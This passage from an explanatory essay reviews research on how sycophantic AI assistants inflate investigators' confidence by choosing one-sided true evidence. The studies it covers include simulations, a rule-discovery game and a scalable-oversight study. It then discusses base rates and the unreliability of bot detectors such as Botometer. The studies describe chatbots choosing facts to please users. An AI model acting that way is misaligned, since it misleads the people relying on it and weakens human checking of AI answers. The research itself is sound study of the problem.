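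| What the journalist knows | Her probability that it is the agency |
|---|---|
| All ten clues | 20% |
| Four favourable clues, which she takes for a fair sample | 94% |
| The assistant looked for four favourable clues among ten and found them | 69% |
| The assistant looked for four favourable clues among 50 and found them | 50% |

Four suspicious posts out of 200 should therefore raise the investigator's confidence much less than four out of ten. An assistant can present only the suspicious posts because she asked for supporting evidence, or because her suspicion affected what a search agent retrieved and opened, as happened in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

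### Warning the reader

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when this kind of selection continues through a long conversation. The simulated user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. In each round, she states which of two hypotheses she believes, the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one, and she updates her belief. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a "factual sycophant" truthfully reports whichever fact better supports what she has just said.

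Suppose the investigator has just stated the false hypothesis. An impartial chatbot would give her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. The factual sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time. The sycophant's evidence therefore tends to strengthen her false belief, whereas impartial evidence would gradually correct it.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened less often with the factual sycophant than with one that could invent facts. However, it happened more often with the factual sycophant than with an impartial chatbot, even when the sycophant chose its fact to please the user in only one round out of ten.

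They then warned the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she could estimate how sycophantic it was from its replies. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the factual sycophant tried to please her in at least a fifth of the rounds. The factual sycophant misled warned users more often than the one that invented facts did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that choosing among true facts leaves fewer signs for the user to detect.

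A simulation of an ideal reasoner shows that the problem can arise even when the facts are true and the reader is sceptical. It can't show how often real people go wrong, and its simulated user has no other source of evidence, whereas a journalist can phone someone.

### A model of an assistant that follows the user's theory

Batista and Griffiths model a more extreme assistant. It draws its evidence from the world as it would be if the user's theory were true. Their model has four steps:

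1. A person sees some initial data, $d_0$, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, $p(h \mid d_0)$.
2. She tells the assistant one hypothesis, $h^*$, which she picks with a frequency that matches her beliefs.
3. The assistant replies with a new piece of data, $d_1$, drawn from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the data that her hypothesis predicts. An unbiased assistant would ignore $h^*$ and draw from the real process.
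4. She takes $d_1$ for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

With the unbiased assistant, she approaches the truth as the data accumulate, provided the truth is among the hypotheses she considers. Each reply from the other assistant tends to fit $h^*$, so she becomes surer over many rounds of whatever she said first.

To find out whether people learn anything on average, Batista and Griffiths average her new belief over every hypothesis she might have stated and every reply she might have received:

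$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) \;=\; p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ on the right equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel. This leaves $p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)$ summed over all possible data, which is the belief she started with. The assistant's replies follow exactly the pattern she already expected, so on average they can't change her belief.

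A small example shows how journalists can learn nothing on average while each group becomes surer of its own theory. Suppose 90 journalists each give the agency a probability of two-thirds. Under step 2, 60 of them name the agency and 30 name a local sympathiser. The assistant then draws one clue for each journalist from the theory that journalist named, using the clue probabilities from the ten-clue example. Of the 60 who named the agency, 40 get a clue that favours it and 20 get one that counts against it. Of the other 30, 10 get a clue favouring the agency and 20 get one against. The 50 journalists with a favourable clue rise to 80%, and the other 40 fall to 50%. The overall average is still two-thirds, but the average rises to 70% among those who named the agency and falls to 60% among those who named the sympathiser.

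If the conversations continue, the 60 become almost certain that the agency ran the account, and the 30 become almost certain that the sympathiser did. They would split the same way whoever ran it, because the choice of clues doesn't depend on who did.

The exact balance depends on step 2. If all 90 named the agency because it was the more likely suspect, 60 of them would get a favourable clue and the average belief would rise to 70%. Investigators usually name their leading suspect, so the group's average belief would probably move towards its first suspicion. In the model, the assistant can also supply any data that the theory predicts, true or not. A search agent that can only quote real documents is closer to the factual sycophant described by Chandra and colleagues.

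### The rule game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's number game. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the later sets, whereas Wason's students had proposed their own. In each of three rounds, participants wrote down what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed the next set. Every example in the confirming, disconfirming and random conditions obeyed the true rule, so these conditions differed only in which true examples people saw.

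| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To conflict with the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| No instruction on how to choose (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically but none about choosing examples, and 11.8% found the rule.

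The 56.8-point fall in confidence is mostly a healthy result. That group's average confidence rating must have started at 56.8 or higher, usually for a wrong guess, and about 70% of the group still hadn't found the rule at the end, so they had good reason to be unsure. With the default chatbot, 94% hadn't found the rule, yet their confidence rose.

The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery. Batista and Griffiths had planned to compare the confirming and disconfirming examples. The difference in discovery (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance, but the difference in confidence was large and clear. They had not planned to compare the default chatbot with random examples, but the difference in discovery there is too large to dismiss, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 34 percentage points.

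They also describe the default chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. They counted two discovery rates as equivalent if the rates differed by less than 11.9 points, twice the default's discovery rate. A safer conclusion is that the study found no difference between the two chatbots.

The experiment also does not show that the default chatbot was trying to please its users. Batista and Griffiths note that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for verification, or continued the pattern because language models favour coherent text. The enthusiastic chatbot's users found the rule somewhat more often than the default's, though that difference could also be due to chance. The cause matters less to an investigator than the fact that an assistant without special instructions gave people examples that hid their mistake.

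### How much depends on the game

The random condition had the highest dropout before the final rating, at 16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. If those who left were mostly the confused ones, the discovery rate for random examples is too high, but dropout can't explain the result. Even if a fifth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would still be about 24%, four times the rate in the default condition. If those who left had kept their original confidence, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

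A more serious limitation is the choice of rule. As in Wason's original game, most people guess something narrower than the rule, such as "even numbers going up by twos". Examples that confirm such a guess can never expose the mistake, while a random set such as 40, 8, 22 exposes it at once. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that positive tests can refute guesses broader than the rule, but Batista and Griffiths didn't test such guesses. Their random examples would have lost much of their advantage against a guess such as "any three numbers", because every set of even numbers would have fitted it.

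Attributions sometimes work like the game. A local sympathiser would post much the same things as the agency, so finding more such posts would raise the journalist's confidence without testing her theory. In other cases, a single piece of evidence can refute the theory, just as one random set of numbers could refute a guess. For example, one photo of the long-haired gun-shop owner whom people accused over the Minneapolis shooting could have refuted the accusation.

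An unbiased sample also helps less in a real investigation, because conflicting evidence is less conclusive. In the game, every example followed the rule, so a single conflict proved a guess wrong. A document that conflicts with the agency theory may be mistaken, forged or irrelevant, and the journalist can explain it away. Nobody can give her a truly random sample of the evidence about an anonymous account, either. The size of the fivefold gap therefore doesn't carry over to investigations, though the mechanism probably does.

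The game was also abstract and short, with a median completion time of 5.4 minutes, and participants had no reason to care what the rule was. An investigator has more reason to be careful, but she may also have spent weeks on a theory and told her editor about it.

### Research that made people surer of a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, July 2025) reports a study of how well people can check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 difficult questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants did real research after seeing an AI's answer.

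The freelancers first gave a probability for each answer, before reading an argument for one of the answers, written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and giving a new probability. The researchers had told them that the AI was correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

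After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even on questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so the research did help them tell good answers from bad ones. The later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers on average.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-generated questions to help them check the argument, but the questions didn't improve their accuracy. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others, and accepting every AI answer would have given them 75%. Ten more people did the research without any AI and averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main study, and two did worse than almost all of them.

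Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This is plausible, and it would be a serious problem for attributions. If an assistant argues that the agency runs Harbour Notes and cites the account's posting hours, the journalist can confirm the posting hours and feel that she has confirmed the attribution.

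But the web may have been misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. In that case, people who had never seen the AI's answer would also have moved towards the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare people who researched the same questions with and without the AI's answer. The ten people without AI are too few for that comparison, and their reported accuracy combines all the questions, so it doesn't show how they did on the ones GPT-4 got wrong.

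Recchia and colleagues also ran a study in which 192 people chatted freely with the older GPT-3.5 before answering similar questions. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Talking to the model therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made them think the wrong ones were more likely. After the chat, people were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

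### An answer without any reasons

People can become overconfident even when the AI gives them no evidence to select from. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked online participants yes-or-no reasoning questions and had them estimate their chance of being right. At first, participants got 66% right and estimated 70%, so they were overconfident by only 4 percentage points.

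In a second experiment, some participants saw a model's answer and could revise their own, while others also saw how confident the model was. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and also seeing its confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy further. But people's confidence rose more than their accuracy, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence.

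These effects came from people who were initially unsure. When they could see the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who were initially sure hardly changed. Answers in which the model was only 80% to 90% confident did not improve accuracy but still increased overconfidence.

An investigator with an open mind may therefore gain the most from an assistant and also become the most overconfident. This overconfidence reflects over-trust in a machine more than confirmation bias, because the participants were not defending a suspicion. Over-trust could still create a suspicion, as the lists of candidates did in Madrid and Florida. The experiment used GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have surpassed. A more accurate model should make investigators more accurate still, but its effect on overconfidence depends on how much more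 they come to trust it.

### One-sided facts and political certainty

The best evidence that one-sided selection itself makes people more certain comes from political conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, who discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the person's view and others to challenge it. Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect.

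*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment, with 1,183 people, in which some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others just validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the increase in certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

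An investigator who turns off a chatbot's compliments therefore removes only the less harmful part of its validation. A dry list of eight sourced facts that all point to the agency could increase her certainty more than praise for her instincts would. She may also not notice that the list is one-sided, since study participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

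Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts, which are closer to an accusation because people had to judge who was in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than a conversation with a model prompted not to be sycophantic did. This comparison doesn't show what people would have thought without any AI.

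A smaller study, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found less effect on confidence. It had 200 people discuss three policy questions with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that ranged from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. But the objective version lowered people's confidence in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the model without special instructions. The study had no group that didn't chat, so the general rise may come from spending several minutes thinking about a topic.

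People also rated the objective version, which disagreed with them, as less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and they trusted it less than the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or its phrasing. Either way, an investigator who picks an assistant by how helpful it feels may end up with one that rarely makes her doubt her theory.

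### A large experiment in which one-sided advice helped

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decision tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

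The ordinary assistant was clearly one-sided, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet the gap between users who leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth smaller than among people who decided alone. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy also improved slightly. If users had taken the assistant's considerations at face value, the gap should have grown, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would.

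The more sycophantic assistant, with a supporting share of 77%, removed nearly all of this benefit but didn't make the gap larger than it was without AI.

These results are compatible with those of Batista and Griffiths because the two studies used different baselines. Batista and Griffiths found that slanted examples did much worse than an unbiased sample, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that slanted advice did better than no advice. A slanted assistant can therefore be worse than a fair one but better than none, especially if more than a third of what it raises goes against the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found an effect only from chatbots prompted to agree or disagree, not from standard ones.

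Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect an assistant to side with them and correct for it, the same correction that lowers the journalist's confidence from 94% to 69% in the ten-clue example. In support of this, they found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. They also tested whether opposing arguments carried more weight because they were newer to people, and found no sign of it.

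Investigators may find this correction harder to make. Someone deciding how much money to give a stranger can think of arguments on both sides, but the journalist can't work out by reasoning alone that Harbour Notes complained about a bus route in 2019. She can become less confident because she distrusts the selection, but she needs the missing document to learn that she has the wrong suspect. Most participants also had little attachment to their leanings, which they had formed about a minute earlier.

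After using the ordinary assistant, people in the experiment were surer that they had made the best decision for themselves, but not detectably surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. An investigator's rising confidence is therefore not in itself a sign of confirmation bias, but it is one if it rises mainly for the suspect she started with, whether or not that suspect is guilty.

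### Whether people check less

A sceptical reader could still catch a one-sided selection if she makes the effort to look for what is missing. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with them. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

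Self-reports like these can show when people feel they are thinking critically and what reasons they give for not doing so. They are weak evidence of how much people check, because someone who forgets to look for an alternative explanation may not realize it. The survey also can't establish cause. Confidence in the AI may make people check less, or people may trust it most on easy tasks, where checking less could be sensible.

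In a later article about the survey, Microsoft Research suggests that people may review AI output less critically when they consider a task low-stakes. This could be a problem early in an investigation. A first search on a hunch seems low-stakes because nobody will publish it, but it can determine which suspect gets all the later attention.

In an experiment reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), three groups of 54 people judged whether AI-generated answers about articles were correct. One group had the full article, one had top-ranked extracts and one had support from a language model. They were right 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% of the time, respectively, and their confidence was almost identical. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but if they are real, people with less of the original text were slightly less accurate without being less confident. However,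 checking answers against a known article is much easier than noticing that a relevant article is missing.

### Almost no tests on investigators

None of the experiments above recruited people because they were investigators. The participants were mostly online volunteers, and the freelancers who worked for Recchia and colleagues came closest to doing an investigation. No participant worked on a realistic case in which they could accuse an innocent person. Professional training might make people better at asking what evidence is missing. But a journalist with a deadline and a theory she has already pitched may be more vulnerable to one-sided evidence than a volunteer who is new to the question.

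The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) describes a small British study of professionals with experience in law enforcement or intelligence. The study is a master's dissertation at Brunel University, due in September 2026. Participants read a deliberately ambiguous counter-terrorism case over three screens. The case includes five indicators, such as travel patterns and online searches, each with a plausible innocent explanation. A control group gets no AI input, and four other groups also see a simulated AI risk score. All participants then explain their decisions. The College's page gives the design but no results.

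The study plans for at least 120 responses, about 24 per group. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.8 standard deviations, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. The case also has no correct answer, so the study can measure whether a score changes people's decisions but not whether it makes them more accurate. Finally, the study tests a risk score rather than an assistant that gathers evidence. It can show whether professionals defer to a machine's number, but the journalist's problem is that she may never see the six clues her assistant left out.

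## Judging bots and matches: scores and base rates

A single number can mislead the journalist even when the evidence behind it is complete. Suppose a bot detector that is "90% accurate" labels Harbour Notes a bot, meaning an account that software runs wholly or partly. She would probably conclude that the account is 90% likely to be a bot. The actual probability depends on what share of comparable accounts are bots, and it could easily be below 10%.

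### Ten thousand accounts

Suppose 10,000 accounts argue about the air defences, and 5% of them are bots. A detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans would flag 450 of the 500 bots and 950 of the 9,500 humans. Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged accounts would be bots, a precision of 32%. If just 1% of the accounts were bots, precision would fall to 8%, even though the detector's error rates hadn't changed.

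| Base rate of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 32% | 2,880 | 680 | 81% |

A flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 9 in every row. Only the starting odds differ, and estimates of those vary widely. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists several for Twitter. The company put spam and false accounts at 5% in 2021, while Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying it, said 20%. Both had money at stake. A scholarly estimate from 2017 was 9% to 15%. Participants in the study guessed 31.9% on average. Starting from that figure would make a flag seem far more conclusive than starting from Twitter's 5%.

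Participants then sorted 20 profiles into bots and humans without learning whether they were right. Their average estimate rose to 37.8%, although the task contained no information about how common bots are on social media. There was no control group, so answering the same question twice may explain part of the rise. Still, an investigator who spends a week looking for bots might easily come to overestimate how common they are.

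A figure for the whole platform may also be wrong for the accounts she is looking at. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed over a million checks that members of the public ran on Botometer, a free bot detector from Indiana University, between 2020 and 2023. By August 2026, the platform had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, against an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. Platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the suspended accounts were bots. But it suggests that shared suspicion carries some information, and that the base rate may be higher among accounts that many people find odd.

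### Counting one clue three times

The journalist will usually have more than one clue. Say that an account which reposts Harbour Notes posts 150 times a day, at all hours, with only minutes between posts. Each of these cues, taken alone, appears in 90% of bots and 10% of humans. If she starts from a 5% base rate and treats them as independent, her odds become

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 9^3 \approx 38$$

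which is a probability of about 97%. One cue alone would have given her 32%.

But the cues overlap, because anyone who posts 150 times a day will probably post at most hours and with short gaps. If the other two cues are always present when the first is, they add no information and the probability stays at 32%. Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose that, among accounts with the first cue, each further cue appears in 90% of bots and 80% of humans, whether or not the other is present. Each multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the probability rises to about 37%. To avoid double counting, she has to ask how common a new cue is among humans who already show the earlier ones.

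Detectors can also agree simply because they flag almost every account. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. It had accounts for 225 people, of whom 86 took an active part, and 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to evade a detector. Two detectors agreed on 94.9% of the accounts because both flagged almost everyone, so their agreement was weak corroboration. One of them, a prompted 24-billion-parameter language model from Mistral, caught 95% of the bots. Its other scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the humans, so a flag from it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

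The human participants' reports were more informative. Bots made up 26% of all accounts, but 47% of the 30 accounts that exactly one participant had reported and 63% of the 19 with two reports. A single report therefore multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by about 2.5. On a network where 5% of accounts are bots, an equally informative report would raise that probability to only about 11%. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

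### The record of the Twitter detectors

For years, most claims about the number of bots on Twitter relied on software like Botometer. Botometer compared about a thousand features of an account with those of accounts already labelled bot or human, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Researchers then picked a cutoff and counted every account that scored above it as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested this practice on 4,134 accounts over three months. Most were easy cases, either American and German legislators or accounts openly identified as bots. They also included a set of accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They then resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, matching the highest scholarly estimate for Twitter.

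At a cutoff of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, 59% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of all bots. When the humans in the sample were German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. The overall figures imply that Botometer flagged only about 2.5% of humans, far fewer than the invented detector above. But it also caught far fewer bots, so at a 5% base rate about 30% of the accounts it flagged would have been bots, almost the same as for the invented detector.

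AUC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, doesn't show this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot will score higher than a randomly chosen human. Because it compares one bot with one human, it doesn't depend on how rare bots are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured an AUC of 0.85 both before and after they changed the share of bots.

The scores also drifted. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots and 7% of the German politicians were above the cutoff on some days and below it on others. A journalist who rechecks an account every morning until its score passes the cutoff will therefore mislabel more people as bots than the published false positive rate implies.

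In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece, Gallwitz and Kreil argued that there was no evidence that human-like political bots existed. They found that Botometer flagged as bots 12% of German members of parliament, 10% of a group of Nobel laureates and 33% of staff at the German news agency dpa. The study of German party followers had counted 9.9% of them as bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil asked for examples, the study's first author sent four accounts. All four belonged to German businesses and had nothing to do with politics, and none appeared to be automated.

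Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that false positives could fully explain the study's 9.9% bot share. A tool that wrongly flags about 10% of people would report about 10% bots in a crowd that contained none. But Gallwitz and Kreil seem to have counted every score above 0.5, while the study used a stricter cutoff of 0.76. False positives must have been rarer at that cutoff, so they may explain less of the result than the two claimed. Party followers may also differ from the politicians and news agency staff the two tested.

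A team at MIT found a reason bot detectors could do so well in their developers' tests and so badly elsewhere. Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems* reports that the researchers downloaded a standard collection of labelled accounts, ran an ordinary model and got 99% accuracy at once. They assumed they had made a mistake. When they looked further, they found that models that did well on one collection were sometimes little better than guessing on another. In many collections, a rule as simple as whether the account had ever "liked" a tweet did about as well as a complex model. The models had learned patterns that came from how each collection was gathered, which were of little use for detecting bots in general.

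### What the developers replied

Botometer's developers accept some of this criticism. In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) write that there is no agreed definition of a social bot and no set of labels known to be correct. They also warn that accuracy may fall on accounts unlike those in the training data, including accounts that don't post in English. But they accuse some critics of choosing small groups with high error rates to dismiss the whole field, and ask critics to contribute labelled accounts that would improve the tools.

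They have a point about selection. The 33% for news agency staff is the worst result Gallwitz and Kreil report, and a journalist shouldn't assume it applies to everyone. But false positives among politicians and reporters matter a great deal to anyone investigating political accounts.

Yang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.99 for a newer version. That version's training data included a set of politicians and bots collected by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, so good results on those accounts would be weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. Earlier, the developers had suggested that some German politicians' accounts were partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found possible automation in one.

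According to the reply, a Botometer score only ranks accounts, so an account that scores 0.7 is more bot-like than one that scores 0.3 but doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being a bot. Botometer offered a separate probability that took the base rate into account. In the developers' example, an account has a score of 0.96 and a probability of 90%, because 10% of accounts that score higher are human. They call this 10% a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of humans that the tool flags, which would be much smaller than the share of flagged accounts that are human. Even a detector's developers can fail to distinguish these two rates, so an investigator should check which one she is reading.

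Bot scores should account for the base rate, but doing so doesn't make a weak detector better at telling bots from people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the adjusted probability at a cutoff from another study and found that 55% of the accounts it flagged were bots and that it missed 71% of bots. The adjusted probability is also correct only if the assumed base rate fits the accounts being checked.

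### Accounts that write with AI

This dispute is now mostly historical. Botometer stopped checking accounts in mid-2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data, and the version that returned in 2024 provides only past scores. Gallwitz and Kreil also argued in 2019 that software could hardly take part in a political discussion without being recognized as software. That objection was fair then, but any current language model can now take part undetected.

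According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), AI-written text has made grammar mistakes and simple repetition obsolete as signs of a bot. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, measured part of this effect on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A text-only detector had an AUC of 0.842 on the original posts. Its AUC fell to 0.785 after a program trimmed links, hashtags, capital letters and repeated punctuation from the bots' posts, and to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing, when Katyal changed the text measurements themselves to resemble those of humans. The AUC of a detector that used account age, followers and other profile data hardly changed, and it was 0.977 in a separate test.

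Account history therefore looks like the better signal, but the test overstates how well it works. The test included no posts rewritten by a language model, and the accounts date from the 2010s. Of the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge, compared with 0.35% of the ordinary accounts in Elmas's comparison group. Bots are easier to distinguish from celebrities than from ordinary people with new accounts and few followers. The share of bots was also high, at 43%. The history-based detector reached 93% precision at that share, but the same error rates would give only about 48% precision in a population with 5% bots.

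Detectors built on language models have not solved the problem of unfamiliar data either. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) compares 11 existing detectors on two collections of AI-driven bots. One of them, LMBot, which gives a language model information about how accounts are connected, was right about 90% of the time on one collection and 49% on the other. The researchers were presenting a rival detector, so they had no reason to make LMBot perform as well as it could. Still, the drop closely resembles what the MIT team found.

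In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, four prompted language models classified accounts correctly 48% to 53% of the time, when about half of the accounts seem to have been bots. Training on accounts from the same network helped a great deal. For the largest Llama model, it raised a score that combines precision with the share of bots caught from 0.48 to 0.75. An investigator facing a new campaign has no such labelled accounts. Today's models are much stronger than the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models tested, but they lack those labels too.

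AI may also make bots more common, because it has made convincing accounts very cheap to run. Suppose the base rate rises from 5% to 20% while the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. Among 10,000 accounts, the detector now flags 1,000 bots and 800 humans. Its precision rises from 32% to 56%, even though it is much worse at detecting bots. It also misses 1,000 bots instead of 50, so an unflagged account now has a 12% chance of being a bot, up from 0.6%. The higher precision would badly mislead a journalist who uses the detector to clear accounts.

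False positives could increase as well. People who aren't fluent in English now use AI to polish their posts, and a detector that looks for machine-written text may flag those posts. Harbour Notes' fluent English is poor evidence of automation. Even proof of automation would be poor evidence that a foreign agency was behind Harbour Notes, because a local activist can schedule posts with the same software.

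### Calling opponents bots

An investigator's politics can influence which accounts she suspects. *Disagree?* (2021), an experiment by the psychologist Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, asked 151 people to judge whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a human or a bot. The researchers expected participants to call an ambiguous account a bot more often if they disagreed with its politics. They found this only in a subgroup more familiar with Twitter or bots. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of bot accusations on Twitter, also reports that the hypothesis failed for the main group.

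The university's announcement, *Don't Agree?* (Vierjahn, 2021), leaves out that qualification. It covers three surveys with about 600 Americans in total and reports that people generally tolerated signs of automation in accounts that shared their views. It also reports that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they had already formed, a finding directly relevant to investigators.

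Later work gives broader support for a partisan effect. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) surveyed 452 Twitter users, who tended to attribute the dangers of bots to their political opponents. In an experiment with 619 people, political leanings explained systematic mistakes in telling bots from humans.

In *Duped by Bots* (Kenny and colleagues, 2022), participants were only modestly good at judging whether 50 Twitter profiles were bots or humans, and leaned towards answering "human". They were better at telling the two apart when they disagreed with a profile's politics, perhaps because they examined those profiles more critically. So political bias can make people miss bots on their own side as well as accuse humans on the other. But Kenny and colleagues had no independent knowledge of which profiles were bots. They relied on the agreement of two machine-learning models, so if both models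 were wrong about a profile, a participant who judged it correctly would be marked wrong.

Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that experienced users might call an account a bot as an insult, to show disagreement, without believing that software runs it. Such an accusation wouldn't be a mistake about the evidence. Private checks avoid this problem because looking up an account doesn't insult anyone. Elmas found that the accounts people checked privately were disproportionately political, promotional or about cryptocurrency, while pop-music fan accounts, which also post a lot and repeat themselves, attracted few checks. This fits the idea that people suspect accounts because of what they promote, though Botometer's mostly English-speaking users may have come across fewer fan accounts.

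Accounts that many people checked and that mostly replied to others had a median bot score of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for accounts that mostly reposted. Elmas suggests that when many people check an argumentative opponent, that opponent is usually human. The score alone is weak support for this, since the tool can't distinguish bots from humans at around 0.48.

One episode suggests that an accusation of bot activity can lead people to check particular accounts. In October 2022, Musk asked his Twitter followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine that many Ukrainians opposed. He blamed a "bot attack" when the vote went against him. Almost three weeks later, during a renewed dispute between Musk and Ukrainian officials, public checks focused on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of the presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak, who had publicly responded with his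 own plan. The timing suggests a link to the accusation, but the records don't include people's reasons for checking.

In this calculation, partisan bias amounts to using different base rates for allies and opponents. If the journalist assumes that 5% of accounts on her side are bots but 30% of accounts on the other side are, a flagged account has a 32% probability of being a bot if it belongs to her side and 79% if it belongs to the other. The different base rates could be correct, because one side may really use more bots. But she needs evidence for the difference that doesn't come from her own earlier bot-hunting, or each opponent she labels a bot will seem to justify labelling the next.

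### Hamilton 68 and the Cracker Barrel logo

Claims about large groups of accounts are even harder to check, especially if the people who make them keep the list private. In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched a dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed the most popular topics and links among 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance connected with Russian influence operations. The Alliance didn't name the accounts, and news organisations often described them as Russian bots.

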